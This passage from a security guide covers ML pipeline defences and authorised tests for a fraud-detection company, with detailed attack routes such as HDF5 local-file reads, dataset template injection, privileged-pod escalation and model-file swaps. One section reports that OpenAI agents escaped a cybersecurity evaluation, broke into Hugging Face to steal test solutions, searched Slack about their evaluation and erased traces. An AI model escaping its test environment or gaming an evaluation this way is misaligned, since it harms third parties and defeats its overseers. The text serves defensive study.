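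| Private package mirror | Packages straight from the public index, including ones with a copied name, if workers can't reach that index | Malicious releases that the mirror copies automatically; anyone who can write to the mirror |
| Signed images | Unsigned images and images altered after signing, if the cluster checks signatures | A malicious image from the approved build; packages that a worker downloads after it starts |

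A pin works best when it includes a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does. A version number alone is weaker because one release can include several files, and an attacker with a publishing token may be able to add another. In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI announcement quoted by Willison (2026), but files can still be added to newer releases. PyPI also warns that pip's "freeze" command, which many developers use to record their packages, saves version numbers without hashes. For build steps such as Trivy's, PyPI recommends specifying the exact commit (a saved change in the repository) instead of a tag.

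Someone eventually has to update the pins, and may choose a malicious release. PyPI suggests a cooldown, in which the installer ignores releases published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the elementary-data attack and both sets of malicious LiteLLM releases. It might not have blocked the torchtriton attack, which PyTorch discovered five days after the first affected installations. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so the company needs a way to make exceptions.

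The controls depend on each other. An intruder who can edit the list of pins without review can replace both a package and its hash. If the fraud company's build had installed the malicious version of Lightning, it would have signed the resulting image, and the cluster would have accepted the signature. Required review could have helped only if the update changed a file that someone had to approve.

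The fraud company's easiest sensible option is probably to stop the worker from installing anything at night. A separate build would install packages pinned by version and hash, and the nightly job would specify the finished image by its hash instead of its tag. Updating a package would then require a change to the repository, which a second person could review. A mirror adds more protection, especially against copied names, but someone has to maintain it and handle researchers' requests for packages it doesn't have.

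### Planting a marker at each point of change

Testers check these controls in the copy of the pipeline, using the same access permissions as real employees. They plant a harmless marker at every point where someone could change the run, then record whether each marker reaches a training worker and who approved it.

| Point of change | Harmless marker | Variation to try |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline definition | A step that writes an agreed line to the log | Upload it directly to the orchestrator, bypassing the repository |
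| Parameters | An unusual but harmless value | Change the nightly trigger as well as a single run |
| Schedule | One extra run on a small sample | Point the trigger at an older pipeline definition |
| Stored step result | An invented payment in the stored output | Run the pipeline again after restoring the code |
| Training code | A line that writes to the log | Propose the change and see whether a job runs it before approval |
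| Packages | A new version of a harmless test package | Put a package with the same name in a test index that stands in for PyPI |
| Container image | A copy of the image with an extra text file | Move an existing tag to the altered copy |

Each marker needs its own text so that the testers can tell which route it took. The testers also have to wait long enough for each change to run. A changed line of code may reach the worker that night, but an altered image may not run until a node downloads it, so the testers should include a node that has no earlier copy.

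Where a rule requires approval, one tester should try to satisfy it alone, using two accounts that a single attacker could realistically obtain. The tester should also get a harmless change approved and then edit it, to see whether the approval still counts. Next, the tester should try to turn the rule off from an administrator account and, if that works, check whether anyone else receives a warning. In the LiteLLM attack, the attacker began overriding the protection and altering the release pipeline about an hour and a half before publishing the release, so a prompt warning might have given the team time to stop it.

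The company passes if no marker reaches a worker unless a second person has approved that exact change, and if an approved marker does reach a worker. A marker that doesn't arrive for an unrelated reason, such as an image that didn't start, counts as untested. The company should repeat the relevant part of the test whenever it relaxes an approval rule, even for a week.

Finally, the testers remove the markers and run the pipeline twice, first with stored results reused and then with reuse turned off. If a marker appears only in the first run, it is still in a stored result. If it appears in both, the testers have missed a place where they or the pipeline saved it, such as an image tag or the nightly trigger.

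## What an untrusted dataset can do to a worker, and how far the damage can spread

Opening the supplier's daily file can be enough to run a program on the worker, with the worker's permissions. Code review and pinned packages protect the parts of a run that the company writes or chooses, but nobody at the fraud company reviews this file as code, because it should contain only payments and labels.

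### How a data file can run a program

Some datasets come with a loading script, a short program that unpacks the data. A loader that supports these scripts runs whatever code the dataset's author put in them. Developers at Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models and datasets, noted in November 2023 that their dataset viewer no longer supported loading scripts. Removing support prevents the most obvious attack, but a dataset without a script can still do harm.

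Some file formats let one file point to another. HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, can keep a table's description in one file and its numbers in a second file named in the first. When a program opens the first file, the HDF5 library opens the second too. This feature, called external storage, is useful for data too large for one disk. But if the first file names a private file on the worker, the library reads that file as if it were data. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, wants to restrict what untrusted files can do without breaking legitimate uses. In *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, the group asks developers whether their work requires external storage, links to other files, virtual datasets (tables assembled from several files) or plugins.

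Ordinary file names can cause the same problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* describes a flaw in Hugging Face's library for loading datasets that let file names in a dataset's metadata point outside the dataset's folder.

A dataset's configuration can also contain templates, which are text with gaps for a program to fill in. For example, a template might build a file name from today's date. Template languages such as Jinja2 allow calculations in the gaps, and unless the program restricts these calculations, whoever writes the template can run Python code. Developers may miss this risk because they think of the configuration as a description of the data.

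*Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) argues that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment and needs the same controls as on a build server. That is a good rule for the fraud company. Its loader may accept many formats although the supplier normally uses one, and an attacker who controls the supplier's upload account can send a file in any of them. The company should therefore accept only one plain format with fixed columns, and reject everything else before a more capable library tries to open it.

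### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face believes the models broke in to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, 2026, and published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27.

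Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions. The first took place at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 UTC on July 13, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
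|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Preparation outside Hugging Face |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through the cluster and network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and removing traces |

The intruders spent only about two and a half of these days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026). Hugging Face's timeline describes a single AI agent, but METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that roughly 700 had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

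### Why an address filter didn't stop local reads

Hugging Face's workers open datasets that the public uploads so that the website can preview the first rows. The agents first tried to make a worker fetch credentials from the cloud metadata service. According to Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, this failed because the workers could load data only from an approved list of web addresses.

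On July 11, the agents uploaded an HDF5 dataset that pointed to files on the worker's own disk. The filter compared only remote addresses with the list, so it didn't check these local paths. The HDF5 library read the files, and the preview service returned their contents as if they were rows of data. The agents thus obtained the worker's source code and its environment variables, which contained production credentials, without running any code on the worker.

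The agents ran code later that day, using a template in a dataset's configuration. Hacktron's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face* explains the flaw based on Hugging Face's public fixes. A dataset could name the type of storage that held its files, and the viewer set up that storage before checking whether the path belonged to the dataset. The template ran during setup, before the check. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents eventually ran code on 41 workers, and that they used a separate HDF5 technique to make a worker return a small part of its memory. A loader that ignores pointers and templates can therefore still leak data through a bug.

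In its first announcement, Hugging Face called both routes code-execution paths, but according to the later timeline, the first route only disclosed files. A tester who looks only for unexpected programs on a worker would miss that route, even though it exposed the worker's passwords.

A better filter would check every path just before the worker opens it, including paths written inside a data file. But a loader may open files in many ways, and its developers can easily miss one. It's safer to run the loader where it can open only the dataset and the software it needs, and to keep passwords out of its environment variables.

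### From one worker to other clusters

Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives times for the main steps on July 11.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 10:10 | Read the worker's service account token and started querying the cluster |
| 17:33 | Used temporary cloud credentials from outside the company |
| 19:53 | Gained root access to nodes, eventually reaching 11 of them |
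| 19:59 | Read an internal database with a password from the worker's environment |
| 20:23 | Read a single stored secret that contained 136 production keys |
| 21:23 | Joined the company's private network with a stolen key |
| 22:43 | Obtained a credential with administrator rights in other clusters |

The agents therefore took about twelve and a half hours to get from their first queries to the credential for other clusters. They did most of it with valid credentials and permissions.

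To get from a worker to its node, the agents requested the node's credentials from the metadata service, and the cluster then accepted them as the node. A node has to be able to request tokens for the pods it runs, so the agents requested tokens for a storage driver, the software that connects disks to pods. The driver's role let it create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agents used it to create a pod with full privileges and access to the node's entire file system, which gave them root on the node. They then set up copies that restarted themselves, so deleting the pods would not have removed them. In ShadowRay 2.0, the attackers only had to submit more jobs to spread to other nodes.

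The node's credentials alone were much less useful. OpenAI reports that another agent obtained credentials of the same kind from a different worker and could read only that node and its pod. The cluster denied the agent's attempts to list other resources or read stored secrets. Kubernetes' limits on nodes worked in that case, but the storage driver's role provided a way around them.

The agents reached other clusters through an internal connector that used the same credential in each one. According to noze, a setup mistake had placed the connector's account in a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted access. Trackr.live quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agent had full control of two clusters within one second. OpenAI instead reports administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod that the agents created in another. It confirms root access on at least one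 node, whereas Hugging Face counted 11. The companies worked from different records, and each may have missed some activity because so many agents were involved.

The agents also copied the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. With it, they could make valid tokens themselves, replacing each one as it expired, until every service stopped trusting the key. The fraud company has a similar risk, because the training identity can use the key that signs finished models. The company should keep that key in a separate signing service, so that an intruder on the worker can't copy it. Trackr.live warns that the intruder could still send signing requests to such a service, so it has to check each one.

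### What the agents accessed

Hugging Face found that the agents opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. The agents also read records of searches made through the dataset service. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. According to noze, the agents read the dataset service's database but didn't write to it, and network records rule out bulk copying.

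OpenAI's report adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached Hugging Face's messaging system. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on public evidence, found that the agents searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their evaluation.

The accounts differ on whether the agents changed source code. Noze, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, says a review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to automated jobs. OpenAI says the agents modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposed code change) and made an automated job contact an outside address. In both accounts, no altered code reached a release. But if OpenAI is right, the agents ran something on the build system, which could be serious even though nobody merged the change.

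The agents stored some of the stolen files in public Hugging Face repositories to collect later, which made them available to other people too. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes finding two of these repositories and retrieving 510 of the 544 files listed there, including stolen files that were largely intact. The uploads covered less than nine hours of the campaign. This is outside evidence that data left the company, and it means an investigator can't assume that only the original intruder has a copy.

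### What Hugging Face repaired

Hugging Face closed both dataset routes, rebuilt the affected nodes, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept. Hacktron found several more changes in the public code. The dataset viewer now supports only the five kinds of storage it needs. Its workers no longer receive a service account token automatically, and they run with fewer privileges. The database login now uses AWS credentials instead of a fixed password. Hugging Face also blocked every pod from the metadata service.

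Closing the two dataset routes prevents a repeat of this attack. The other changes matter more in the long run because they limit what an intruder can do with the next flaw in a loader.

### Barriers around a compromised worker

An unprivileged container runs its program without root access or other special privileges. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* explains the main settings. A read-only file system prevents malware from surviving a restart. Another setting stops a program from regaining privileges that the container has given up, and a filter blocks many of the requests that could exploit a flaw in the kernel (the core of the operating system, which all containers on a node share). These settings take little effort to apply, but machine-learning software doesn't always support them. According to Domino Data Lab's *Kubernetes pod security*, for example, the company's platform runs pods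 as ordinary users and removes their extra privileges, but doesn't support a read-only file system.

These settings would have made little difference to the first steps of the attack on Hugging Face. A program doesn't need root access to read its own environment variables or contact the metadata service. Unprivileged containers mainly help against an attacker who tries to break out through a flaw in the node's software.

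Admission rules would probably have helped more. The cluster applies them to each new pod before accepting it, even if the requester has permission to create pods. The presenters of the podcast Dark Perimeter say Hugging Face had no rule against pods with full privileges or access to the node's files. Such a rule would have blocked the agents' pod despite the storage driver's excessive permissions. But some system software needs these powers, so administrators usually exempt certain namespaces from the rule. An intruder who can create pods in an exempt namespace can therefore avoid it.

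Network policies can stop a worker from connecting to other namespaces, the metadata service or the internet. Blocking known malicious addresses wouldn't have been enough at Hugging Face, because the agents used reputable public websites. The program on each worker checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded its results there. The fraud worker needs to connect only to its storage and the few services required to start and finish a job. If all other connections are blocked, an intruder can't use a public website to control it.

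Network policies usually don't cover pods that use the node's own network. AWS lets customers limit how far replies from the metadata service can travel, but these pods can still receive them, according to trackr.live. Some storage drivers need the metadata service for particular features, so the company should first test blocking all access to it in its copy of the pipeline.

Running jobs on separate nodes limits what an intruder gains by taking over one machine. If the release job shares a node with the worker that opens the supplier's file, an intruder with root access to that node can reach both. But storage drivers generally run on every node, so separation does little good if the intruder can use the driver's token to create pods on other nodes.

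The company therefore also has to limit credentials. A worker that only converts a file doesn't need the default service account token, and Datadog's documentation advises turning the default off for such workers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials for machine identities. At Hugging Face, narrow permissions would have mattered more than short lifetimes, because the agents could often obtain fresh credentials. A separate credential for each cluster would also have made it much harder for the agents to move between clusters.

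### Flaws on shared GPU machines

Containers need extra software to use a graphics processor. On nodes with NVIDIA processors, this is often the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the node and connects the processor to each container. The toolkit needs high privileges to do this, so a flaw in it can let a container take control of the node.

Researchers at the security company Wiz found such a flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in 2024 and another, CVE-2025-23266, in 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a malicious container could use the second flaw to get root access to the machine. NVIDIA's toolkit runs small setup programs, called hooks, when a container starts, and an attacker could make a hook run their own code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. The flaw affected toolkit versions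 up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixed it, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025).

The third, CVE-2026-24260, became public on July 1, 2026. The toolkit checks something and uses it a moment later, and an attacker may be able to change it in between. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates its severity at 8.5 and says it could let an attacker run code and gain privileges, but doesn't say whether the attacker could escape a container. As of November 13, OffSeq, which tracks vulnerabilities, had found no reports of attacks that used it.

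OffSeq lists no fixed version, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* says 1.19.1 contains the fix. An administrator who relied on OffSeq's entry could leave the machines unpatched even though a fix is available. The toolkit is also easy to overlook because it is installed on the node, so rebuilding a job's container image with new packages doesn't update it.

Three serious flaws in three years are a good reason not to rely on containers alone to separate users who don't trust each other. Dataconomy (2025) reports advice to prioritize patching machines that run untrusted or public images, especially if several users share their graphics processors. An attacker can compromise even a machine that isn't accessible from the internet by tricking someone into running a malicious image on it.

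At the fraud company, the notebook user is probably the more direct concern, because the 2025 flaw takes effect when a container starts and that user can choose a job's container image. The supplier's file can run code only in a container that has already started, so an attacker who used the file would also need a way to start another container. A kernel flaw could let either the notebook user or that attacker take control of the node.

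### Containers, virtual machines and dedicated nodes

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Many cloud nodes are already virtual machines, which separates the company from the provider's other customers but doesn't separate two of the company's own jobs in containers on the same node.

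| Arrangement | Protection between jobs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on a shared node | One flaw in the kernel or the GPU toolkit may expose every job on the node | Lowest, because jobs can share processors and memory |
| A virtual machine for each job | An attacker usually needs a further flaw to reach another job | Extra memory and start-up time; sharing a graphics processor is harder |
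| A dedicated node for each job | There is no other job on the node to attack | Unused capacity whenever the job doesn't fill the machine |

Suppose the fraud company rents a machine with eight graphics processors for $40 an hour, and the nightly job uses two of them for two hours. If other jobs would have used the remaining six, dedicating the machine to this job wastes $60 a night, or $21,900 a year. The company could rent a smaller machine, but providers may not offer the right size.

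The company could open the supplier's file on a separate small virtual machine, since this doesn't require a graphics processor, and convert it to a plain table for the training worker to read. If this takes 15 minutes a day on a machine that costs 20 cents an hour, it adds about $18 a year. The converter only needs access to read one file and write another, so an attacker who took it over would find little to steal. It won't catch false fraud labels, and the training worker should still reject anything that isn't a plain table. But this looks like the best use of a small budget, because the code most exposed to the supplier would no longer run beside the payment history.

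Giving a worker more credentials than it needs is unsafe even when the worker is strongly isolated. If Hugging Face had run each worker in its own virtual machine, the first malicious dataset could still have disclosed the passwords in the worker's environment variables. OpenAI now requires the research workloads involved in the incident to run in micro-VMs, small virtual machines designed to start quickly. At first, it also blocked all outside network access for those workloads, which suggests it didn't consider the virtual machines enough on their own.

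### Starting from an ordinary worker

To find out how far an intruder could get, testers start from a worker with no special access. They run it in the copy of the pipeline, with the same image, service identity, node type and network rules as the worker that opens the supplier's file. They put fake secrets wherever production keeps real ones.

The testers begin by uploading files through a copy of the supplier's account. One file points to a marker outside the dataset's folder, and another names that marker in its metadata. A third has a harmless calculation in a configuration field, and if the loader treats the field as a template, the result of the calculation will appear. If the loader supports scripts, the testers add one that writes a line to the log. They try every format the loader accepts, and look for markers in previews and error messages as well as in the finished data.

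Even if the loader rejects all these files, someone may later find another flaw in it. The company therefore gives the testers a command line on the worker, and they record what they can reach from there.

| Target | What the testers try | What the company should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Search the worker's files and environment variables, and ask the cluster for stored secrets | Access to today's input and output only |
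| Nodes | Request the node's credentials, and try to create a harmless pod that can read a marker on the node | Neither |
| Namespaces | Connect to a test service in each namespace, and try to create a pod there | Only the services the job needs |
| Other clusters | Try to connect, then try each test credential they have found | No connection |
| Internet | Contact a test server and a public file-sharing site | Only the addresses the job needs |

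Whenever the testers find a new credential within the agreed scope, they go through the table again with it. They write down each step so the company can see which credential led to which machine. This is more useful than a list of everything they reached, because removing one permission early in the chain may close several later routes.

If the worker has no permission to create pods, its failure to create a privileged one doesn't show whether the admission rules work. To check those rules, the testers need an identity that is allowed to create pods, such as the storage driver's. They first create an ordinary pod with it, then request a privileged one, which the cluster should refuse. If the driver doesn't need to create pods, the company should also remove that permission. As with job submission, the testers should compare each failed connection with a successful one from an approved position.

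On nodes with graphics processors, the testers check the toolkit's version without trying to exploit it. They include nodes that the cluster starts only when it's busy, since these may use an older machine image. The company then gives the testers root access to one node in the copy, as if someone had exploited a new flaw, and they go through the table again. If they reach only the data for jobs on that node, the company can patch the next toolkit flaw without suspecting every cluster. If they find a storage driver's token that can create pods anywhere, the company has the same weakness that let the agents spread at Hugging Face.

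## Whether the saved model is the one that was trained

An intruder who never gets into a worker may still be able to replace the model file it produces. At the fraud company, anyone with write access to the artifact bucket can replace the trained model before the release job loads it. The code, data and training log would all be correct, because the training went as planned.

The replacement may run the attacker's code on the machine that loads it, or it may be a different model that approves payments the real model would have blocked. A safer file format can keep the attacker's code from running, but it doesn't stop anyone from changing the weights.

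### Replacing a registered model

Hawkins describes replacing stored models on SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning during authorised tests. On SageMaker, read access to the service and write access to S3 were enough. The testers downloaded a registered model's files, put a command in one of them and uploaded the package to the same place. Once deployed, the model gave the testers control of the machine that served it.

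The testers didn't have to change the registry, because its entry only points to the files. If the fraud company approves a model on Monday and someone overwrites the files on Tuesday, the registry still lists the model as approved. The approval should therefore record a hash of the files as well as their location.

On Azure, the testers used a data scientist's access token to download a model and replace its files. Hawkins doesn't name the minimum role this requires. A company that repeats the test on Azure should write down which roles its test account has, or it won't know how many other employees could do the same.

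Stealing a model requires only read access, and the integrity checks described below would not prevent it, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged.

Hawkins also points out that an attacker who controls the serving machine can intercept the data sent to the model. At the fraud company, that machine receives every live payment. An attacker with write access to a storage bucket could therefore gain access to customer data that was never stored there.

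### Why loading a model can run code

In both tests, the model was saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of these call a function with arguments stored in the file. Complicated objects need these calls, but an attacker can name a function that starts a program. Python calls the function while it reads the file, before the loading program can check whether it has received a model. Joblib, a common way to save models built with the scikit-learn library, uses the same format.

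Python's documentation warns developers never to load a pickle that someone could have tampered with. That rules out any pickle in a bucket that many people can write to.

Testing the model can't protect the fraud company's release job, because the job has to load the model first. Hawkins adds that an attacker can attach the command to the existing model instead of replacing the model. The altered model would score payments exactly as before, so it would pass the comparison with the current one.

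Several formats reduce the danger. scikit-learn's *Model persistence* compares pickle with two of them, skops and ONNX. Safetensors, which Hugging Face designed, stores only weights.

| Format | Can loading the file run an attacker's code? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle and joblib | Yes | The danger itself; otherwise they are convenient and save almost any Python object |
| skops | Less easily, because users can check part of the contents before loading | Slower, supports fewer types of object, and needs the same software environment as training |
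| ONNX | scikit-learn rates it the most secure of the three it compares | Doesn't support every scikit-learn model, and the original Python object is lost |
| Safetensors | No, because it holds only a header and numbers | The program that uses the weights has to come from somewhere else |

PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that the format also limits the size of the header, so that a malformed file can't exhaust the machine's memory. The security company Trail of Bits audited the Safetensors library before its sponsors made it their default, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The skops documentation is more cautious and still advises users to load only files from sources they trust.

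Some programs keep pickle but restrict what it can do, as PyTorch does in its "weights only" mode. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious checkpoint corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code even in that mode. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. A company that relies on restricted loading has to keep the loader up to date.

A company can also stop using pickle for its models but overlook another file that uses it. MLflow offers ways to save models without pickle and a setting that blocks models that could run code. But it still uses pickle for SHAP explainers, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. The fraud company might well save an explainer with its model so it can tell customers why it blocked a payment. Testers should list every file that the release job and the live service load, including any explainers.

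None of these formats protects the weights from tampering. Suppose a simple fraud model adds 1.4 points for a new device and 0.9 for a foreign card, and the company blocks any payment that scores 2 or more. A payment with both features scores 2.3, so the company blocks it. If an attacker changes the 1.4 to 0.9, the same payment scores 1.8 and goes through. The altered file is still a valid Safetensors or ONNX file, and a scanner that looks for malicious code will find none.

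### Uploading a model to a stranger's bucket

Even a very short gap between saving and loading a model can give an attacker time to tamper with it. In the Vertex AI flaw that Hadad called "Pickle in the Middle", an attacker had about two and a half seconds.

The flaw was that Google's Python library used a default bucket without checking who owned it. The library built the bucket's name from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so whoever first created a bucket with that name owned it.

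The attacker had to know the project ID, which is often public. The attack also worked only if the customer didn't already have a default bucket in that region and the developer relied on the default instead of naming a bucket. The attacker then created the bucket and let any Google Cloud user read from it and write to it, so that the customer's upload and Google's own service would both work normally.

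An attacker would have struggled to replace the file by hand in time, so Hadad used a small program that Google Cloud starts whenever a file arrives.

| Time after upload | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | The program detected the new model |
| 1.4 seconds | The program finished replacing it |
| 2.5 seconds | Google's service read the replacement |

The program finished with about a second to spare. When the customer deployed the model, it ran Hadad's code, which took the serving machine's credentials from the metadata service. Those credentials let him read model files from other deployments and list the names of the customer's BigQuery tables.

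Hadad found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library, the latest when he tested it. In 1.144.0, released on March 31, 2026, Google added a random value to the bucket name, which makes the name very hard to predict. In 1.148.0, released on April 15, it added a check of the bucket's owner, which rejects a stranger's bucket even if the name is right. Versions 1.141.0 to 1.143.0 came out before either fix, so testers should treat them as vulnerable too.

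The Hacker News reports that Unit 42 saw no attacks that used the flaw and that it had no CVE number when the article appeared. A scanner that searches for CVEs could therefore miss it. Google can't fix every customer's copy, because the faulty code runs wherever the customer installed the library. The Hacker News advises checking notebooks, build jobs and training pipelines as well as production services.

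A company that had used its default bucket for years was safe in that region, because nobody else could take the name. A new project was more exposed. The pipeline copy the fraud company builds for its testers would be a new project, so an outdated library could be vulnerable there even though the same version in production was not.

A similar flaw had already affected Vertex AI Experiments, which tracks training runs. NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* (2026) says a stranger could create buckets with predictable names in advance, then steal or poison models and run code. It covers versions from 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0, and rates the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, lists no known exploitation.

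Version 1.133.0, released on January 8, 2026, required developers to specify a location when they saved a model to Experiments, according to Google Cloud's *Changelog*. Two months later, Hadad reported the same mistake in the ordinary upload function. Whoever fixes a flaw like this should search the rest of the code for the same pattern. According to NVD, customers don't need to do anything about CVE-2026-2473, but an old container image may still contain an affected version of the library, and there's little reason to keep it.

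An ownership check can also go out of date. Unit 42's *The Global Namespace Risk* describes how an attacker can delete a company's bucket and create one with the same name in the attacker's own account. Services that were sending files to the old bucket then send them to the new one. The fraud company should check the owner at every upload and let very few people delete the bucket.

### How one malicious model can expose the others

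A model downloaded from a public repository may already be malicious when the company first stores it. Unit 42's ModeLeak demonstrates the risk of deploying a malicious model on Vertex AI. The researchers exported an ordinary model, changed the container image named in its settings to one that gave them remote control, then imported the altered model and deployed it in their test project.

The model ran under an identity with read-only access, which was enough to list the clusters in the project where Google ran the deployed models, download other deployments' container images, and copy every deployed model from storage. The researchers also copied adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a large language model. Google's web console didn't let customers export these language models, but the identity could read the bucket that held the weights.

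Even after Google's fixes, Hadad obtained credentials in 2026 for a service account with the same name. They still gave read access to other deployments' models, including a complete one with its trained weights. The fraud company should assume that any model it deploys on such a service may be able to read the others in the same project.

A safer weight format wouldn't have helped, because the researchers had put their code in the container image. The company has to check everything that comes with a model, including its settings, its container image and any program that prepares its inputs. Unit 42 recommends letting only a few people deploy models in projects that contain sensitive ones. The fraud company could try outside models in a separate project that has no valuable models to copy.

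### Checkpoints and resumed runs

An attacker can change a model before training finishes by replacing a checkpoint. If a training run crashes, the orchestrator may restart it automatically from the latest checkpoint. An attacker who can write to the bucket where checkpoints are stored can replace the latest one and wait for a crash, or cause one. Interruptions are common on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice.

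If the checkpoint is a pickle file, loading it can run code on the training worker, which can read the full payment history. An attacker who replaced the finished model would instead gain access to the release job or the serving machine.

If the attacker changes only the weights, the resumed run continues from the altered values. More training may gradually undo the change. Suppose the company starts each night from the previous night's checkpoint, and each night's new data corrects 20% of the remaining alteration. The fraction left after n nights is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 21% after a week. But training corrects a weight only when the data contains examples that depend on it. If the alteration affects a rare kind of payment, the correction could be much slower or might not happen at all.

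A signature on the finished model doesn't reveal that a checkpoint was tampered with, because the worker really did produce that model. The worker has to check the checkpoint before resuming training from it. Most checkpoints are never loaded again, so a company may not think to protect them. Deleting old ones helps a little, and Hawkins recommends it for model artifacts in general. The company should still keep a few trusted ones, because after an intrusion it will need one from before the attacker arrived.

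### Hashes and signatures

The worker calculates a hash of the model before the model leaves the machine, and the release job compares it with the hash of the file it is about to load. This works only if the attacker can't also change the worker's hash. A hash stored in the same bucket as the model can detect a damaged download but not a deliberate replacement.

The release job should also download the model only once, then check and load that local copy. If it checks the file in the bucket and then downloads it again to load it, an attacker can replace the file between the two downloads. Hadad's program needed only 1.4 seconds for a similar swap.

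A keyed hash, or HMAC, makes it possible to store the result next to the model. The worker combines the file with a secret key k:

tag = HMAC(k, file)

The release job recalculates the HMAC tag with the same key. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, recommends HMAC for data that passes between systems with different levels of trust. HMAC's weakness is that anyone who can check a tag can also create one, so the key has to stay secret everywhere it's used.

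AWS's Python library for SageMaker used HMACs to protect files in S3, but anyone with permission to look up certain settings could read the key. NVD's *CVE-2026-1777 Detail* (2026) covers one version of the problem, in which a training job's description contained the key. Someone who could read that description and change the job's stored files might be able to run code the next time the job started. Forged files didn't trigger an integrity error, according to OSV's *SageMaker Python SDK has Exposed HMAC*.

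In May, AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) disclosed that model descriptions also contained a key. One component, which loaded models for the Triton serving program, skipped the check. In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) reported a key in pipeline descriptions.

An attacker with the permissions in Hawkins's SageMaker scenario, read access to the service and write access to S3, could probably have forged a valid tag. Reviewers checking access might not have flagged those permissions, because being able to view a model's description sounds harmless.

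For version 3 of the library, AWS responded to the September report by switching to public-key signatures. These use two keys:

signature = Sign(private key, file)

Verify(public key, file, signature) = valid or invalid

The public key can check a signature but can't create one, so it doesn't matter who reads it. The private key stays with the person or program that submits the work. Versions 3.11.0 and 2.257.2 include the fixes for all of these reports, but models and pipeline definitions made with the older versions may still contain a key until someone rebuilds or updates them.

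### What each control stops

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file for a set period. It's useful for checkpoints and finished models, which nobody has a good reason to edit. With some services, the lock protects only the existing version of a file, and a user can still upload a newer version under the same name, so the release job has to request the exact version that the worker saved.

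| Attack | Hash, stored separately | Public-key signature | Write-once storage | Bucket-ownership check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone overwrites the model in the company's bucket | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, if the release job requests the exact version | No effect |
| A stranger's bucket receives the upload | Stops it, if the program that loads the model checks | Stops it, if the program that loads the model checks | No effect, because the stranger controls the bucket | Stops it |
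| Someone makes the registry point to an old, genuine model | Stops it, if the release job expects tonight's hash | Stops it only if the signature also covers the date or run | No effect | No effect |
| Someone replaces a checkpoint before a run resumes | Stops it, if the worker checks the checkpoint | Stops it, if the worker checks the checkpoint | Stops it, if the worker requests the exact version | No effect |
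| Someone alters the training code or data | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Finding the kind of change in the last row requires records of how the company trained the model.

For the fraud company, signatures are probably the best place to start, if a separate service holds the private key and each signature identifies the run. The signature should cover the whole package, since ModeLeak's researchers needed to change only the container image in it. Naming the upload bucket explicitly takes almost no effort, and Hadad recommends it even with the fixed version of the library. Write-once storage also helps with recovery, because an intruder can't destroy the last good model.

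### Replacing a test artifact at each storage point

Testers can check these controls in the copy of the pipeline. Using an identity with the same write access as a real employee or job, they put a harmless, marked version of the stored item in every location that a later step loads from.

| Storage point | Harmless replacement | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared data | A copy with one invented payment | The training worker rejects it before training |
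| Checkpoint | A copy with one weight slightly changed | The resumed run refuses to load it |
| Finished model | A working copy that gives one invented payment an agreed score | The release job rejects it before loading |
| Registry entry | An entry that points to the marked model | The release job rejects the model |
| Upload bucket | A bucket in another project that the company owns | The pipeline refuses to upload to it |
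| Storage for the live service | The marked model, placed there after release | A newly started serving machine refuses to load it |

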